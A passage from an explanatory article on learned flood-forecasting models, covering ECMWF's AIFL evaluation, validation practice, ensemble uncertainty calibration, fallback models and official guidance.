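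Taccari and colleagues trained the model in two stages because records of past weather differ systematically from live forecasts. The first stage used ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of weather over land, for 1980 to 2019. The second continued training on ECMWF's one-day-ahead forecasts for 2016 to 2019, using the 2,010 rivers with suitable data. In the test years, the second stage raised the mean modified KGE from 0.21 to 0.44, mostly by improving very poor simulations. However, the score fell by more than 0.1 on 22.7% of the rivers.

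For warnings, the team ran AIFL on the weather of 1980 to 2024 and fitted a Gumbel curve to the simulated yearly peaks. This is the generalised extreme value curve from the Ahr estimates with the shape parameter $\xi$ set to zero. A forecast counts as a 20-year flood if it exceeds the 20-year flow in the model's simulated history, and an observed flood counts as one if it exceeds the 20-year flow from the gauge record. Using separate thresholds corrects for a steady bias. A model that always simulates 80% of the true flow would rarely reach the observed 20-year level, but it would reach its own 20-year level as often as the river reaches the observed one.

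The choice of curve affects estimates of rare floods. With the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from Altenahr, a shape parameter of zero gives a 100-year flood of about 200 m³/s, compared with 227 m³/s from the gauge record and 315 m³/s when the historical floods are included.

The test covered 2,003 rivers from January 2021 to September 2024. The median KGE was 0.66 and the median NSE was 0.53. Taccari and colleagues scored floods twice, once with the model's own thresholds and once with thresholds from the gauges for both forecasts and observations:

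| Return period (years) | Floods detected, own thresholds | False alarms, own thresholds | Floods detected, gauge thresholds | False alarms, gauge thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% | 46% | 59% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of forecast floods that did not happen. The test covers about 7,500 river-years, so about 375 floods should have exceeded the 20-year level and about 75 the 100-year level. If the table pools all rivers, AIFL detected none of them.

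Where a model detects no floods, any alert it gives is false, so the zeros in the third column mean only that it gave no alerts at those levels. ECMWF nevertheless reports zero false alarms at all return periods up to 50 years, which also conflicts with the 14 to 16% in the first three rows.

Taccari and colleagues write in their conclusion that AIFL identified a third of 50-year floods, which doesn't match the table either. Both could be true if the table shows the median river, because a model that detects a third of such floods still misses the one on the median river. In either case, AIFL missed most of the rarest floods.

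The test counts a forecast of the right size on the wrong day as both a miss and a false alarm, which makes AIFL look worse than it is. However, the test also used weather forecasts made only one day ahead for all ten days of output, which makes AIFL look better. When the team used weather forecasts made ten days ahead, the median KGE fell to 0.22, and the median NSE was negative beyond five days.

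The flood that Storm Henk caused in Belgium shows how much a return period depends on whether the thresholds come from the gauge record or the model. At Straimont, which drains 182 square kilometres, the river peaked at 56.5 m³/s on 3 January 2024. Six days earlier, AIFL had forecast about 50 m³/s. It also forecast about 70 m³/s for 4 January, when the river carried 53 m³/s. The gauge record puts the 5-year flood at 55.1 m³/s, so this was roughly a 5-year flood. The model's own thresholds are much lower, and by them it was at least a 20-year flood. ECMWF describes it as an approximately 1-in-20-year event. The forecast was useful, but it is evidence about a fairly common flood.

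Comparing a model's forecasts with its own thresholds can produce the right alert despite a prediction ceiling, but it can't recover the size of the flood. Suppose a river's 5-year flood is 100 m³/s and its 50-year flood is 200, and a model simulates them as 90 and 140. If a flood of 400 arrives and the model outputs 150, the forecast still exceeds the model's 50-year threshold and triggers the highest alert. But an emergency manager deciding which streets to evacuate needs to know that the flood is twice the size of a 50-year one, and can't tell this from the forecast. Taccari and colleagues warn against reading AIFL's peaks as physical flows without further correction.

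They also compared AIFL with Google's older model on 1,218 rivers. Google's model had the higher median KGE, 0.678 against 0.636, while AIFL did better on 43% of the rivers and on 55% of those draining less than 1,000 square kilometres. These figures don't apply to version 2 of Google's model.

### Retraining on the whole record

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that once a service has finished testing, it has little reason to leave floods out of training. Cohen and colleagues designed version 2 to use flow data from 1980 to 2024, with ERA5-Land weather filling in for the years before the forecast archives begin. Each network they tested was trained without two or three of those years. A network trained on all the years differs from every network they tested, and no flood is left over to test it on.

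The earlier tests measure how well a training method works, so they still give some evidence about a model retrained on more data. The extra data will probably improve its average score, but the tests are a weaker guide to its accuracy on a particular river. When Taccari and colleagues repeated AIFL's whole training from three random starts, the median KGE stayed between 0.660 and 0.674, but the score of a typical river varied with a standard deviation of 0.051.

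A modeller can run some checks without withholding a flood from training, such as computing the prediction ceiling of an ordinary LSTM from its final weights and running design storms through the trained network. These checks can reveal that a network is unable to predict a large flood, but they can't show whether the large floods it does predict are accurate.

An experiment on the Mississippi suggests how sensitive a network can be to which data its developers hold back from training. In *Accelerating HEC-RAS*, Holmberg, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate, a fast network that imitates a slower physics-based program. That program, the US Army Corps of Engineers' HEC-RAS, computes water levels and flow along a river channel. The team trained one network for each of 67 stretches of river on the program's hourly output for 2002, which had a moderate flood; 2008, which had a 50-year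 flood in May; and 2011, which had a larger one.

Holmberg and colleagues compared two networks' forecasts of the 2011 flood on the Mississippi below Vicksburg. One had trained on 80% of the data from 2002 and 2008, with the other 20% held back as a validation set to check it during training. It forecast a peak that was far too low, and its water levels oscillated wildly. The other had trained on all the data from both years and followed the flood with reasonable accuracy. The researchers conclude that even the standard practice of holding back a validation set can make a model less reliable in extremes.

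Their paper also contains a second, conflicting account, in which the network that failed had trained on 2002 and 2008, and the one that succeeded had also trained on the first quarter of 2011, which included the rising flood. But they give the size of the added data as 8,737 hours, which is the whole of 2011. If this account is correct, the successful network had trained on part or all of its own test data.

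The first account is puzzling too. The held-back data were apparently the last fifth of the two years joined end to end, which would be August to December 2008. Both networks would then have trained on the 50-year flood in May, so its absence from the training data couldn't explain the failure. The firmer result, which appears in both accounts, is that a network failed badly on a flood larger than those in its training data. Even that test was easier than a real forecast, because the networks received the true upstream flow and downstream water level at every hour.

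### Recognising a forecast that is out of range

A forecaster who can't test a model on floods left out of its training needs some sign, at the time of the forecast, that the model may be unreliable. The networks in the hurricane experiment gave no such sign.

One method compares the new inputs with the training data. In 2021 the researchers Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a general version for maps made with machine learning, based on a dissimilarity index:

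$$\mathrm{DI}(x) = \frac{\min_i d(x, x_i)}{\bar{d}}$$

Here $d(x, x_i)$ is the distance between the new inputs $x$ and training example $i$, with more weight on the variables that matter most to the model, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between training examples. If the average distance is 2, the index is 0.25 when the nearest training example is 0.5 away and 1.5 when it is 3 away. The model's area of applicability consists of the predictions whose index is below a limit set from the training data.

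A service could apply the index to rainfall over one, three and five days and to the wetness of the ground. The index would flag the wettest design storms in the Swiss experiment, which brought more rain than any training day. But it would give no warning for the largest flood on the Chli Schliere, which the LSTMs couldn't reproduce even though it was in their training data. It also wouldn't help when familiar inputs lead to an unfamiliar outcome, as with Hurricane Lee, or when a drought is longer than the period the model processes.

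Taccari and colleagues measured how far ECMWF's rainfall forecasts would have to shift, on average, to match the distribution of rainfall in ERA5-Land. For the median river the shift was 4.5% of the average rain on a wet day, but it exceeded 11.9% for a tenth of the rivers and reached 63.8% for one. The differences varied most in Africa and South America. A flood service can use this comparison to find where a model trained on past weather needs correcting, but not to judge whether tomorrow's storm is unusual.

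Another method is to train several networks from different random starts and watch how much they disagree. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested it with ten LSTMs on 269 rivers in western Canada. They trained on 1980 to 2005 and tested on 2013 to 2022, with a median NSE of 0.75. Their measure divides the typical error by the typical disagreement:

$$\mathrm{UDF} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(y - \hat{\mu})}{\hat{\sigma}_e\sqrt{(M+1)/M}}$$

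Here $y$ is the observed flow, $\hat{\mu}$ the average forecast, $\hat{\sigma}_e$ the spread of the forecasts and $M$ the number of networks. A value of 1 means the spread matches the errors, and a value of 10 means the errors are ten times as large as expected from the spread.

| Observed flow, relative to the river's 1980–2005 record | River-days in the test | Error relative to spread |
|---|---|---|
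| Above the 90th percentile | 100,974 | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 13,295 | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 14.4 |
| Above the highest flow on record | 603 | 17.9 |

The ratio was about 2 on ordinary days. The last row therefore describes a forecast with a narrow range but a very large error on the days when a warning matters most.

Part of this increase comes from sorting days by the flow that occurred, which favours days when the forecast was too low, an effect like the forecaster's dilemma in tests of weather records. Gallant and Wilson also sorted the days by forecast flow, which is known when the forecast is made, and the ratio still rose to 4.3 for the highest tenth of days. Flow measurements are less accurate in floods, typically by 10 to 20%, which adds to the errors but not enough to explain the growth.

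The networks give similar forecasts because they share training data, design and training error. If ten networks forecast between 55 and 60 mm a day and the flood reaches 180 mm a day, the forecasts differ by only a few millimetres but are all about 120 mm too low. The spread measures only the part of the error that differs between networks.

Error grows faster than spread, so multiplying every spread by a fixed number doesn't solve the problem. In Gallant and Wilson's data, errors were about 2.5 times as large when the spread was twice as large. They recommend a correction that depends on the flow.

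The spread between the networks' predictions ranked the forecasts well by error. Removing the 10% of days with the widest spread cut the typical error to 29% of its original size, compared with 14% for a perfect ranking. But removing the 10% of days with the highest forecast flow cut it to 35%, so a forecaster learns little more from disagreement between the networks than that the river will be high.

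A network can also predict the uncertainty of its forecasts, as Google's version 2 does. Cohen and colleagues scored only the mean of each predicted distribution, and Li asked them to check how often the observed flow falls within the predicted range. Konold and Schulz explained that the range may be poor in floods because the training error gives every day equal weight, so rare floods hardly affect it. In the Swiss test of probabilistic LSTMs, a third of the most extreme flows were above the 99th percentile of the forecast. A wider range can lead to false alarms, as some overestimates by Kapoor and Chandra's model did.

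Recent gauge readings are a more direct check, because a forecaster can see whether the river is already above the forecast. Version 2 doesn't use them, although Konold and Schulz note that many of its test rivers have readings in near real time. Chaopeng Shen's group has built an hourly model that uses recent readings and is based on diffusion, the technique behind AI image generators. Tkacik (2026) reports in *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* that the model can take in new readings without retraining and generally outperformed the best hourly deep learning models on 516 US rivers. The check fails if the flood destroys the gauge, as happened at Altenahr.

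### Fallbacks

The most common safeguard is to run a physics-based or conceptual model alongside the learned one. ECMWF can do this with GloFAS. The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute has built an adapter that runs Google's open-source model in Delft-FEWS, a platform that many flood agencies use for their models. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports that the model's forecasts there were comparable to those of locally calibrated conceptual models.

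Computing time needn't be an obstacle to running a physics program such as HEC-RAS on a single river system. HEC-RAS took 139 minutes to simulate a year on all 67 stretches of the Mississippi basin, and the surrogate took 40. If computing time is proportional to the length of the simulation, HEC-RAS would need about four minutes for a ten-day forecast.

A second model helps only if it fails on different floods. The LSTM and the hybrid failed in different ways in the withheld-flood test, which is some evidence that it does. A large disagreement between two such models is a reason to call in an expert. Agreement is weaker reassurance, because both usually run on the same rainfall forecast. At Straimont, the AIFL forecast issued on 27 December missed the flood because the weather forecast contained too little rain, and any river model given that forecast would have had the same problem.

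Human forecasters are the other established safeguard. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Community HydroAgent*, write that services rarely use raw output from process-based models as the final forecast. They cite recent comparisons in which systems that involved a forecaster did better than learned models alone, even when the rainfall data contained large errors. Forecasters can also use information that no model receives, such as a report that debris has blocked a bridge.

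Experts' knowledge is hard to pass on, so one research team turned part of it into a procedure for a large language model. The language model compares a new storm with similar past floods and estimates a range for the peak flow and the total volume. It uses this range to choose parameter sets for a conceptual model, which computes the flow. The procedure stops three times for an expert's approval. On the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the observed peak fell within the estimated range, allowing a 5% tolerance, in 10 of 14 floods. The median Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), for which 1 is a perfect score, was between 0.72 and 0.75 when the language model narrowed the range and 0.66 when it did not.

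A forecaster who judges a storm by its closest precedent relies on past floods as much as a trained network does, and may also underestimate a flood that has no precedent. Yang, Qiu and colleagues list floods beyond the historical range among the pressures on human forecasters.

A service can also skip the river model and warn on rainfall alone, when measured or forecast rain over a catchment passes a set amount. Such an alert can't level off as the storm grows, and it works on small streams without a gauge. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for how much water the soil can absorb. With a 100 mm trigger, a 110 mm storm on soil that can absorb 120 mm sets off an alert, but no flood follows. An 80 mm storm on soil that can absorb only 20 mm sends 60 mm into the river without an alert.

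The US National Weather Service reduces this problem with flash flood guidance, an estimate of how much rain in one, three or six hours would make small streams overflow. It updates the estimate as the soil gets wetter or drier. The estimate still relies on a model of the soil, but not on a forecast of the flood's peak. Rainfall alerts are most useful for judging whether a flood is likely, and other methods are needed to estimate its size. The alerts also depend on the rain forecast if people need more than a few hours' notice.

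### Official guidance

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, has mostly addressed data and control. Cohen and colleagues point to three of its frameworks. The Unified Data Policy of 2021 commits member states to exchange Earth system data freely. WIS 2.0 sets out how national services share those data in real time. The Integrated Processing and Prediction System passes the output of global models to national services. Global forecasts are meant to support national warnings.

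The WMO's 2025 report on the status of early warning systems, quoted by Nearing and Cohen, describes local data and local and Indigenous knowledge as critical to effective warnings, but it found that services still seldom use that knowledge systematically when they assess risk. Hwirin Kim, who heads the WMO's section for hydrological modelling and forecasting, welcomed Google's release of its code in 2026 and said the organisation supports open, compatible tools that its members direct. A national service can retrain the released model on its own gauges without handing over the data. Li noted that the released code differs from the pipeline Google runs, so a service can't evaluate Flood Hub by testing the code.

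This guidance sets no standard for how accurate a learned model must be in a rare flood before a service relies on it. Researchers have made more specific demands. Konold and Schulz asked Google's team to report how many floods version 2 detects, how many of its alerts are false and how far it misses the peaks. They also want to know how often a day's highest flow exceeds the upper end of the forecast range, which hourly records from Austrian and German rivers could show. Gallant and Wilson ask anyone who publishes an ensemble to check the size of its spread as well as its ranking.
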